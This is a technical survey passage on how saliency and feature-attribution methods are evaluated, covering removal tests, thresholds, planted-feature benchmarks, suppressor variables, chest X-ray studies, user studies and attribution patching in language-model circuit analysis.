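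In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020), Richard Tomsett and colleagues assessed the reliability of the removal measures as psychologists assess the reliability of their tests. If one method is more faithful than another, a reliable measure should usually rank it higher on individual images, and different measures of faithfulness should agree with each other. They found that the measures could fail on both counts. Researchers also computed nominally identical measures in different ways, for example with different replacement values, and these details significantly changed the results. An average over thousands of images can still show clearly which method scores best, but it is weak evidence that this method gave the better map for a particular image.

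Anna Hedström and colleagues followed in 2023 with MetaQuantus, which tests measures by making changes to the input or model with a known expected effect. A measure's scores should stay almost the same after a change too small to matter and differ clearly after a drastic one. A measure that fails either check is unreliable. Even if it passes both, it may still be measuring the wrong thing, because the checks only show that it ignores small changes and responds to large ones.

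Lukas Klein and colleagues published the largest comparison, the LATEC benchmark, in 2024. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) reports that the benchmark covers 17 attribution methods and 20 measures in 7,560 combinations, and cites it as evidence that conflicting measures make rankings unreliable. Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, did best overall. Earlier comparisons of this kind had left it out, so even a careful ranking depends on which methods the researchers include as well as which measures they choose.

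### Thresholds

Some measures first turn the map into a yes-or-no mask by keeping every pixel above a threshold. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, shows that the threshold alone can decide the winner. The study compared seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, using a network that had learned to detect melanoma. For each map, Aksoy scaled the scores to between 0 and 1, applied a threshold, and measured how well the resulting mask overlapped the lesion. The overlap is the area that the mask and lesion share, divided by the area that either covers. For four of the methods the results were:

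| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

XRAI applies Integrated Gradients to regions instead of single pixels. LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its own test score does not change. A map whose scaled scores are all 0 or 1 produces the same mask at any threshold, which would explain LIME's constant test score. The other maps have many intermediate scores, so a higher threshold shrinks their masks.

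Ordinary Integrated Gradients' score at one threshold differs from its score over all thresholds by over 200 percentage points. The abstract describes this figure as a change in rankings, but the method ranks last of the seven at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The change in LIME's position is better evidence that the threshold can alter rankings.

Aksoy measures the overlap at 19 thresholds and computes the area under the resulting curve, which ranks XRAI first and LIME second. This avoids relying on one arbitrary threshold, but weighting all thresholds equally is also a choice. The test also measures plausibility, since a map scores higher for marking the lesion whether or not the network used it.

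Elangovan and Ting found a similar reversal when they ranked networks instead of attribution methods. They computed maps for 2,430 chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning and measured how much the masks overlapped, with a threshold of 0.2. With LayerCAM, the InceptionV3 network had more stable maps than DenseNet201 (overlaps of 0.777 and 0.699). With Grad-CAM++, another relative of Grad-CAM, DenseNet201 had the more stable maps (0.690 and 0.643). A hospital comparing the two networks by explanation stability could therefore favor either one, depending on the attribution method.

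### Who wins a 2026 comparison

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proposes a method called the Routing Game and includes an unusually thorough comparison on ViT-B/16, an image classifier built from attention layers. Like LRP, the Routing Game passes the output score back through the network, but it treats each step as a player choosing a route. A "temperature" setting controls how strongly the score concentrates on the best routes. The table shows the leading method on each measure over 565 ImageNet photographs, except stability, which used 200 of them.

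| Measure | Leader | Leader's score | Plain gradient | Leader proposed in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the map's scores on the object (higher is better) | Routing Game, tuned | 0.711 | 0.411 | yes |
| Highest-scoring pixel on the object (higher) | KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.361 | no |
| Top-ranked pixels on the object (higher) | Routing Game, tuned and averaged | 0.836 | 0.386 | yes |
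| Area for the first 5% of pixels removed (lower) | AttnLRP | 7.77 | 8.45 | no |
| Area for the first 20% of pixels removed (lower) | AttnLRP | 6.43 | 8.08 | no |
| Selectivity, another removal measure (lower) | LRP-γ | 4.45 | 6.03 | no |
| Largest change after small input changes (lower) | Routing Game, default | 0.166 | 1.290 | yes |
| Average change after small input changes (lower) | Routing Game, default and averaged | 0.115 | 0.922 | yes |

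Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed KernelSHAP in 2017. AttnLRP, by Reduan Achtibat and colleagues (2024), extends LRP to attention layers. LRP-γ is a variant of LRP that gives more weight to positive contributions.

The Routing Game leads on four of the eight measures, but each lead comes from a different version, so no single map has all four. The tuned version that puts most of its scores on the object has a largest change of 0.729, over four times that of the default version. The default version puts only 0.509 of its scores on the object and, by the paper's theorems, is equivalent to an existing LRP rule with the attention pattern held fixed.

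None of the paper's versions scores best on any removal measure. The researchers tried 2,021 settings across all the methods on a separate set of 50 images, and the table reports results for the settings that located the object best. Those settings put the methods at a disadvantage on removal, so the paper also reports results with settings chosen for removal. With these, the Routing Game's area for the first 20% of pixels improves from 7.48 to 6.78, which still doesn't match AttnLRP. The paper concludes that the LRP rules are more faithful.

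KernelSHAP's win depends on how the test treats ties. KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a segment the same score, and the test counts a hit if any pixel in the top segment lies on the object. When the researchers instead picked one pixel at random from that segment, KernelSHAP fell behind the averaged Routing Game.

The plain gradient ranks last on all eight measures. This is unsurprising on the removal measures, because the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and blacking out a fifth of an image is a large one. The result is a good reason not to use the plain gradient to predict the effect of removing pixels from this network's input, but it doesn't show that the gradient's values are wrong.

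### How much text to keep

Tests on language models remove words instead of pixels, and the results can depend on how many words remain. One family of "soft" tests keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets it to zero. The sufficiency version then measures how close the model's next-token probabilities stay to the originals. A method that gives every token a high score keeps most of the text, so it can do well without identifying which tokens matter.

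Huang and Chan measured the effect on film reviews with a Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average, the plain gradient 21 and Integrated Gradients 18. Random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency and the plain gradient got 0.087. Only Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words, did better than random, with 0.138.

Their correction raises every score to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 keep 45% of two tokens on average. Raising both to the power 0.5 gives 0.9 and 0.3, which keeps 60%. The ranking stays the same. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and compute the area under the curve.

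With this correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency across five datasets for both models tested. The results were less clear for the reverse test, which removes the high-scoring words. On one model the plain gradient beat random scores by 0.878 to 0.779, and on the other it lost by 0.490 to 0.499. Huang and Chan's method did best on this test for both models, though on one of them only by 0.520 to 0.517. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the text remained. The models may need context to do the task at all, or the maps may get the top few words wrong, and Huang and Chan say they can't tell which.

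When a test removes words, the model normally redistributes its attention among the remaining ones. Huang and Chan therefore also run a version with the attention fixed at its original values. This isolates the effect of losing the words' content, but it tests a computation the model wouldn't carry out on the shortened text.

### Deletion, replacement and random rankings

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compare each explanation with random ones. They keep the 20% of tokens that a map ranks highest, remove or replace the rest, and record how much of the original prediction remains. They repeat this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, so an uninformative map should average 50%.

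In their example, a model rates the phrase "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty input gets 0.50. If the map picks "gorgeous" and "seductive" and the test deletes the other words, the score is 0.72, so the two words preserve $(0.72 - 0.50)/(0.78 - 0.50)$, or 79%, of the signal. If the test instead replaces the other words with words from other texts, the score is 0.61 and the two words preserve only 39%. The win rate falls from 92% to 68%.

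One study tested attention weights and gradients as explanations for seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, on four English datasets. In the deletion test, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had a win rate against random below 50%, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. Half of the 18 were within five points of 50%, which is too close to conclude that all of them were worse than random. Others were clearly worse, such as GPT-2's gradients, which had a win rate of 29.5% on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The gradients often ranked words like "a" at the start of a sentence above the words that carried the sentiment.

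Replacing parts of the input instead of deleting them could reverse the order of attention and gradients. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 on the same sentence-pair dataset, attention had a win rate of 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement, while gradients had 84% and 83%. In five of 28 comparisons for attention, the change moved the win rate across the paper's 55% cut-off for positive evidence.

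Neither operation is always stricter. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, while replacement gave higher ones for most models on long film reviews. Deleting 80% of a long review leaves little that resembles a review. Replacement keeps the length natural but can introduce words that point to another answer, so Basu and Chakraborty filter out words strongly associated with a label. They recommend reporting both results and treating the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty.

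Comparing against random sets also shows when a high score means little. In a related experiment on the steps of models' written reasoning, removing the steps marked as important from one model's answers had an effect of 0.95, where 0.5 counted as a pass. But the explanation beat only 19% of randomly chosen sets of steps, because removing almost any steps had a large effect.

The old argument about retraining has also come up for language models. F-Fidelity, a test by Zheng and colleagues (2025), fine-tunes the model on inputs with parts removed or replaced, so that such inputs are no longer unlike its training data. Basu and Chakraborty object that this evaluates a model nobody has deployed. Their test does not change the model, but some of the inputs it uses are unlike the model's training data.

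Another way to avoid odd inputs is to average over everything that could plausibly stand in a word's place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score a prompt token by comparing the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability when that one token is unknown:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_{t} P(t \mid \text{rest of prompt}) \, P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with } t \text{ at position } \mu)}$$

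The weights come from the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 when a review contains "good", 0.1 when it contains "bad" and 0.4 when it contains "long", and the rest of the prompt makes these words 50%, 30% and 20% likely. The weighted average is 0.56, and the score for "good" is $\log(0.9/0.56)$, about 0.47. If the context had made "good" almost certain, the score would be close to zero, because knowing the word would add almost nothing. Deleting "good" could still have a large effect even then, because the two calculations measure different things. The averaged one also takes a lot of computation, since the full sum has a term for every token in the vocabulary.

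### Explaining an answer written in steps

The tests so far treat the output as a single prediction. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, these tests miss the prompt's indirect influence through the intermediate steps, and so does the gradient of a single logit. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover this influence with a method called CAGE. At every generation step, they use an ordinary attribution method to score both the prompt and the text the model has already written. They set negative scores to zero and scale the scores for each step to add up to 1. Then they multiply the scores along each path from the prompt to the answer and add up the products.

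Suppose a model writes one intermediate sentence, which gets 0.8 of its influence from prompt sentence A and 0.2 from B. The final answer gets 0.6 from the intermediate sentence, 0.4 directly from B and nothing directly from A. The usual approach counts only direct influence and gives A a score of 0. CAGE gives A $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ and B $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.52$. With all the scores in a matrix $\mathbf{A}$, one formula covers paths of every length:

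$$\mathbf{Y} = \mathbf{A}(\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A})^{-1}$$

This assumes that influence passes through the steps in fixed proportions, and it discards any evidence that a sentence made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz present it as a simplified picture of how influence spreads, not a description of the model's internal computation.

A deletion test of CAGE replaced whole prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, from the most important to the least, and recorded the probability of the original output. CAGE had a smaller area under the probability curve than the usual approach in all 80 comparisons, across five underlying attribution methods and three datasets. The average improvement was 11% on two datasets and 16% on the third, a set of maths problems. Some gains were tiny, such as a drop from 0.185 to 0.184, but their consistency is good evidence that the indirect routes matter for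 this test.

The same results are less useful for comparing the underlying methods. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions that need several steps, Integrated Gradients had an area of 0.412 with CAGE, while a method that replaces one sentence at a time had 0.307. The second method scores each sentence by replacing it with end-of-text tokens and measuring how much the probability of the output falls, which is almost exactly what the test does. This gives it an advantage over Integrated Gradients, which has to predict the effect of the replacement without carrying it out.

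## Tests where the right answer is known, and tests on practical tasks

Removal tests have no correct map to compare with, so researchers disagree about what the scores mean. In known-answer tests, researchers create a correct answer by adding a feature to the training data and checking that the trained model relies on it. They then see whether the map marks that feature. Other studies measure whether maps help with a task, such as noticing that a classifier has misclassified an X-ray.

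### Planting a feature

If a watermark is added to every photograph of one of two bird species, a network trained to tell the species apart could still rely on the birds' appearance. To ensure that the network used the watermark instead, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, gave each photograph a new label at random and then added the watermark only to photographs with a positive label. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a network that doesn't use the watermark should get about 50% right. On 200 test images, such a network's chance of reaching 95% is below one in $10^{40}$, so a network that does this well must be using the watermark.

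They scored each map by the share of its total absolute value that falls in the region $F$ where the watermark goes:

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

The same region counts for photographs without a watermark, because its absence is good evidence for the negative label.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of planted feature: watermarks, blur, pixel noise, and changes of brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks passed 95% accuracy. None of the five methods tested on those networks (plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently put nearly all of its score in the right region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its score in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for random scores. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. For most combinations of method and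 feature, the share of the score in the right region barely rose during training, although the networks' growing accuracy meant that they were relying on the planted feature more.

This score penalizes noisy maps heavily. If a watermark covers 5% of an image and each of its pixels scores five times as much as a pixel elsewhere, the watermark gets only 21% of the total, though a person would spot it at once. Saturation can also make the plain gradient small at a watermark that has already had its full effect, in which case the gradient correctly measures the effect of tiny changes but doesn't help locate the watermark.

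An earlier study shows why the random labels matter. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The trained network classified 97% of empty backgrounds correctly, so they treated a mask covering only the background as the correct map. Zhou and colleagues then trained a network on that dataset and found that it did well with either the background alone or the animal alone, so a correct map of such a network could mark the animal too.

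The 2020 study compared 15 methods with this mask, using the structural similarity index. The plain gradient scored 0.62 and Integrated Gradients 0.70. VarGrad, the variant of SmoothGrad that uses the variance of the gradients, scored 0.075. The study also used a second mask, which weighted the background by the method's own map of an empty background. VarGrad scored 0.98 with that mask, the best of all the methods. But the second mask mostly tests whether adding an animal changes the map, so a method that is wrong about the background both times can still score well.

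Adebayo and colleagues also tried to find mislabelled training images. They compared each image's map from a network trained with the wrong label to its map from a network trained with the right one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, and they concluded that the maps might not reveal labelling errors. But this test doesn't have a known answer, because if a network still classifies a mislabelled dog as a dog, and for the same reasons, its map shouldn't change.

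### Faults the user doesn't know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, checked the model more directly. In one experiment, they trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to the images of children who hadn't reached puberty. They then added the tag to untagged images that the network had assigned to other age groups, and counted how many switched to "pre-puberty". A network counted as relying on the tag if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

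A useful method should mark the tag for the first kind of network but not for the second. The table shows how similar each method's maps of tagged images are to a map that marks only the tag.

| Method | Bone age, network relies on tag | Bone age, normal network | Dog breeds, network relies on tag | Dog breeds, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
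| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps look much the same whether or not a network relies on the tag, so an auditor who saw a bright tag on one of them would learn little about whether the network used it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal network than for the one that relied on it. If we looked only at networks that rely on the tag, all four methods would seem to work, and guided backpropagation would seem to work best.

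The test's design may explain part of this. The 10% limit shows that adding the tag rarely changes a normal network's decision to the tagged class, but the gradients at the tag may still be nonzero, so a plain gradient map could correctly be bright there.

A user who has no reason to suspect a tag may look only at images without one. The maps of those images can't highlight the tag, so the user would have to notice something else odd in them. With guided backpropagation, the maps of untagged hands from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.75, so there was little difference to notice. With the plain gradient, the similarity was 0.37, but a user who has only one network can't make that comparison. All four methods also performed poorly when the planted feature was a blurred background, even on images that contained the blur.

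*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It measured how well explanations alone can distinguish networks that rely on a planted feature from networks that don't, and found that the explanations often contain this information in a form that people can't see. This supports using software to read maps, but the software needs to learn from examples of both kinds of network, and users don't have these examples when the fault is unknown.

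### Finding a trigger, and the edge detector

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted triggers of the kind an attacker might use. They pasted a small picture, such as a smiley, into one in every 3,000 training images and gave each altered image a wrong label. After training, pasting the smiley into a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

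They applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images containing such patches, for two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They scored each method by the correlation between its map and a mask of the patch. For comparison, they also scored an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, consistently beat it. The plain gradient, LIME and three other methods did only modestly better than the edge detector on average.

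This comparison sets a useful minimum, because a map that does no better than an edge detector gives the user no reason to run the network. But the correlation also penalises maps for incomplete coverage. The patches were 64 by 64 pixels in training images of 224 by 224, about 8% of the area. A map that marked only an eighth of such a patch, and nothing outside it, would satisfy an engineer looking for the trigger, but its correlation would be only about 0.34.

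Casper and colleagues concede that planted triggers may be much easier to find than real faults, because training links the trigger to the output unusually strongly. If so, a method that fails to find planted triggers is unlikely to do better on subtler faults. But planted features are also stranger than natural ones. A network trained on random labels has learned nothing useful about birds, and its gradients away from the watermark may be noisier than those of a normally trained network. A poor score on such a network may then overstate how badly a method does on ordinary ones.

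Researchers have tried to limit this problem in different ways, but greater certainty about the right answer has generally meant a less realistic network. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared pairs of models for which they knew only that a feature mattered more to one than to the other. This assumes less about what the models learned in training, but Zhou and colleagues object that a model can ignore a feature even when it correlates with the label. *AttributionLab* (2023) sets a network's weights by hand, which removes the need to guess what the network has learned. The paper acknowledges that its synthetic settings may look primitive compared with real data.

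### Features that help without being related to the answer

One popular definition of the right answer in known-answer tests is that a map should mark only features related to the label. However, using other features can improve a model's predictions. In the earlier example with two sensors, the model $x_1 - x_2$ uses $x_2$ to cancel the noise in $x_1$, although $x_2$ is unrelated to the signal. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable.

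*Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can predict the disease more accurately from blood pressure and age together than from blood pressure alone.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a case where the noise cancels only partly. The label is $-1$ or $1$. Feature $x_1$ is the label plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$, and $x_2$ is noise with standard deviation $s_2$. The two noises have a correlation of $c$. The best possible classifier is linear, and its weights satisfy

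$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

With $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, the ratio is $-1.01$, so the plain gradient of this classifier ranks the unrelated feature first by a small margin. The classifier should use this feature, because adding it to $x_1$ raises accuracy from 87% to 97%.

Wilming and colleagues count this as a failure of the gradient, since they define an important feature as one with a statistical association to the label. By their definition, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and common versions of SHAP fail too. They also examine an alternative called the "pattern", which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For $x_2$, dividing the output by $w_1$, this is

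$$c\,s_1 s_2 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2 = 0$$

so the pattern correctly shows that $x_2$ is unrelated to the label. But suppose the second sensor breaks and returns zero. The classifier's accuracy falls back to 87%, and an engineer who had read the pattern as a description of the model wouldn't have seen this coming.

Both explanations are correct, because the gradient describes the model and the pattern describes the data. Removal tests rank the gradient higher here, since deleting $x_2$ makes the predictions worse. A benchmark that rewards only features related to the label would rank the pattern higher. The two kinds of test can therefore give opposite rankings even when neither contains a mistake.

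The same distinction applies to changing a feature. In the first example, more noise in the room raises both sensor readings and leaves $x_1 - x_2$ the same, but editing only the second sensor's number changes the output. The gradient describes the effect of editing the number, but people often read it as the effect of changing what the number measures.

If a hiring model gives gender a high score, an auditor can't tell from the score whether the model favors men or uses gender to correct another feature that differs between men and women. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports this problem in many methods on synthetic data, but describes its extent in practice as hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields.

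### Chest X-rays

Radiologists can mark where a disease is in a medical image, which provides a different kind of answer to compare saliency maps with. In an influential 2022 comparison, Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on chest X-rays from Stanford. Grad-CAM generally located findings best, but all seven methods did worse than radiologists, and Grad-CAM fell furthest behind them on small findings with complicated shapes. Its maps were more accurate when the network was more confident, so a bad map could plausibly warn of a bad prediction, but the study didn't test that.

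In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer (an image classifier built from attention layers) on X-rays from one American hospital. They then ran both models on new X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the model and site, 47% to 66% of the findings the models flagged were wrong, so a warning of likely errors would have been valuable.

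On the Stanford images, the brightest point of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM map fell on the finding 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for a point chosen by radiologists. To see whether the maps could identify errors, the researchers measured how far each one concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total score inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

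If the chest covers 60% of the image and gets 90% of the score, $E$ is 1.5. A uniform map has an $E$ of 1.

The table shows how well two signals separated the convolutional network's correct flags from its wrong ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence is how far the prediction was above the threshold for raising a flag. The last column shows the effect of adding $E$ to a detector that already used confidence and the prediction's stability when the image was mirrored.

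| Site | Confidence | Map's focus on the chest | Change from adding the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

In Hanoi, the map contained some information about which flags were wrong, but adding it made the detector worse. The researchers had fitted the detector at the training hospital, where flags with maps focused on the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong than other flags with the same confidence. In Hanoi, such flags were more likely to be right, so the detector adjusted its warnings in the wrong direction. Differences in the mix of diseases at the two hospitals probably caused much of this reversal. Refitting the detector with local labels removed the reversal but still did not clearly improve the detection of wrong flags.

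The transformer's results were no more encouraging, and neither were those from LIME and SHAP maps. Grad-CAM also passed the randomisation test on both models, so its maps did depend on what the models had learned.

For the convolutional network, there is a mathematical reason to expect little from Grad-CAM. The network averages its last feature maps and takes a weighted sum. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, its map $M$, up to a constant factor, therefore adds up to the logit $z$ minus a constant:

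$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = HW\,(z - b)$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid and $b$ is the constant term. The map shows where the evidence for the finding is, but the amount of evidence is already in the logit. A confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence, usually a shadow somewhere in the chest.

But the chest is a large area, and a map that highlights the wrong lung still gets a perfect score on this measure. The study therefore shows only that a plausible overall location isn't a useful warning sign. Radiologists might still get more from the details, since Chapagai and colleagues didn't test how radiologists use the maps.

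An audit by a team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad did include radiologists as readers. According to The New Indian Express, the team compared heatmaps from four vision-language models, which process images and text together, with regions marked by radiologists. The heatmaps from MAIRA-2, a model for writing X-ray reports, overlapped better with those regions, but the two readers rated those from another model, MedGemma, higher. The researchers suggest that a broader heatmap can be more useful because radiologists also examine the area around an abnormality. Ratings from two readers are weak evidence of what radiologists in general prefer.

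The newspaper didn't report how the team produced the heatmaps. Models such as MAIRA-2 can write the coordinates of a finding as part of their answer, without using gradients. The audit therefore isn't evidence for or against gradient-based maps, but it is another case in which the model with the better overlap score wasn't the one experts preferred.

### Do the maps help people?

In the 2020 debugging study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. For a normal model, the median rating was 4 with the plain gradient or SmoothGrad. For a model trained on misleading backgrounds, it was 2, and some people still recommended the model. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because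 the predicted breeds were wrong, which people who know the breeds can see without a map.

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people and told only some of them what kind of fault to look for. Participants who weren't told gave a faulty model a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation. SmoothGrad made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The median with SmoothGrad was the same for participants who were told. Those participants rejected the faulty model only when given TCAV, which measures how much the output depends on a concept the user chooses, such as "hospital tag".

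Other experiments measured people's performance instead of their opinions. Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that LRP maps helped people learn which image features a classifier responded to, but people still largely couldn't predict its answers to new images. Giang Nguyen and colleagues (2021) tested whether attribution maps helped people judge an image classifier's answers. The maps were no more helpful than similar training images, and on a harder task with dog breeds, the maps made teams of people and AI less accurate than the AI alone. Automatic scores for the maps also correlated poorly with how well the teams did.

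Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) studied 457 American clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A good model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with Grad-CAM-style heatmaps. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps, but the difference between these two results was not statistically significant. The heatmaps for the biased model showed that it used irrelevant features, such as bone density, so the failure lay in how the clinicians used the heatmaps.

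Maps have helped more when users knew what they were looking for. Andrew Ross and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier on images with a grey square in one corner whose shade gave away the answer. They then penalised any gradient at the pixels that the network was supposed to ignore, by adding this term to the training error:

$$\lambda \sum_i \left( m_i \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} \sum_k \log P_k \right)^2$$

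Here $m_i$ is 1 for a pixel to ignore and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. When the squares became uninformative in the test images, the penalised network kept most of its accuracy, while an ordinary network lost much of it. This result is the evidence that the correction worked. A map that was blank in the corner wouldn't have been enough, because the slope there could have been zero even if a large change to those pixels still altered the network's output.

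Daniel Ziegler and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite stories so that a language-model classifier would miss a description of an injury. A tool that marked influential words and suggested replacements cut the average time per successful rewrite from 20 minutes to 13. The study doesn't separate the effect of the marks from that of the suggestions.

### Attribution patching

Researchers can test which components of a language model produce an answer by replacing a component's activation with its activation from a different input, a technique called activation patching. For example, a model should complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a second prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". Let $L$ be the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" on the first prompt. If replacing one attention head's activation with its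 value from the second prompt lowers $L$ from 4 to 1, the effect of the swap is $-3$.

Each swap takes its own run of the model. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 144 attention heads, so testing every head at each of 15 tokens takes 2,160 runs. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

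Here $a$ is the original activation and $a'$ is its replacement. Apart from the sign, this is gradient × input with $a'$ as the zero point, applied inside the network. Unlike an ordinary saliency map, the score predicts the result of a specific change. Anyone with the weights can make that change, so researchers can get a known answer without planting a feature.

The estimate can be wrong when the slope changes between the original and replacement values. Suppose $L = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$, the saturated function from earlier. Replacing $a = 2$ with $a' = 0$ lowers $L$ by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Going from 0 to 2, the slope at the starting point is 1, so the estimate is 2, twice the true effect. Integrated Gradients averages the slope between the two values, which gives the correct effect in both directions.

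János Kramár and colleagues found in 2024 that saturation is a real problem in attention layers. If a head splits its attention between two tokens and gives one of them 99%, the slope of that share with respect to the difference between the tokens' attention scores is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$. A swap that lowers the share to 1% changes the score difference by about 9.2, so the estimated change in the share is about 0.09, while the true change is 0.98. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights after the swap instead of relying on the slope.

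They also found that positive and negative effects along different routes through the network can nearly cancel, so a small error on one route makes the estimated total badly wrong. They reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and combining the results. Even without these corrections, attribution patching did better than the other fast approximations they tested.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods of this kind on several language models and tasks. One part of it tests how well they find a circuit, meaning the set of components and connections responsible for a behaviour. A method ranks the connections, and the testers keep only the highest-ranked ones and replace the activations passing through the rest with values from another prompt. If $m$ measures performance on the task, the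 circuit's score is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

Suppose the whole model has a logit difference of 4, a model with every connection replaced has 0, and a circuit with a tenth of the connections has 3. The circuit then recovers 75% of the performance. The testers repeat this for circuits of different sizes and summarise the results with two scores. The first improves as performance rises, and the second improves as performance gets closer to 100%. A circuit that reaches 120% because it leaves out parts that hurt performance improves the first score and worsens the second.

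Gradient-based attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best in this part of the benchmark. The strongest attribution methods included versions of attribution patching that average gradients over several points, as the saturated example suggests. The benchmark also includes a small model built with a known circuit, so researchers can check rankings against that circuit as well as against measurements.

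Swapping activations has some of the problems of removing pixels. If two heads in a model can each do the same job, swapping only one may have almost no effect. Replacing most of a network's activations also creates combinations that no real prompt produces. A good score therefore applies to the task, the pair of prompts and the kind of swap used in the test.

Later work has improved on the benchmark's first results. In a shared task at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop, teams found better circuits by combining several methods and by making the scores less sensitive to noise. Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2025) replaced the slopes in attribution patching with LRP's coefficients. For the outputs of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, the ordinary estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, compared with 0.956 for the LRP version.

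Such a low correlation means the gradient can be useless for predicting a large change at some components, even in a model where it can be computed without difficulty. The result also favours LRP. Its scores depend on how a network is built, and measured swaps can be used to test whether they describe the network's components correctly.
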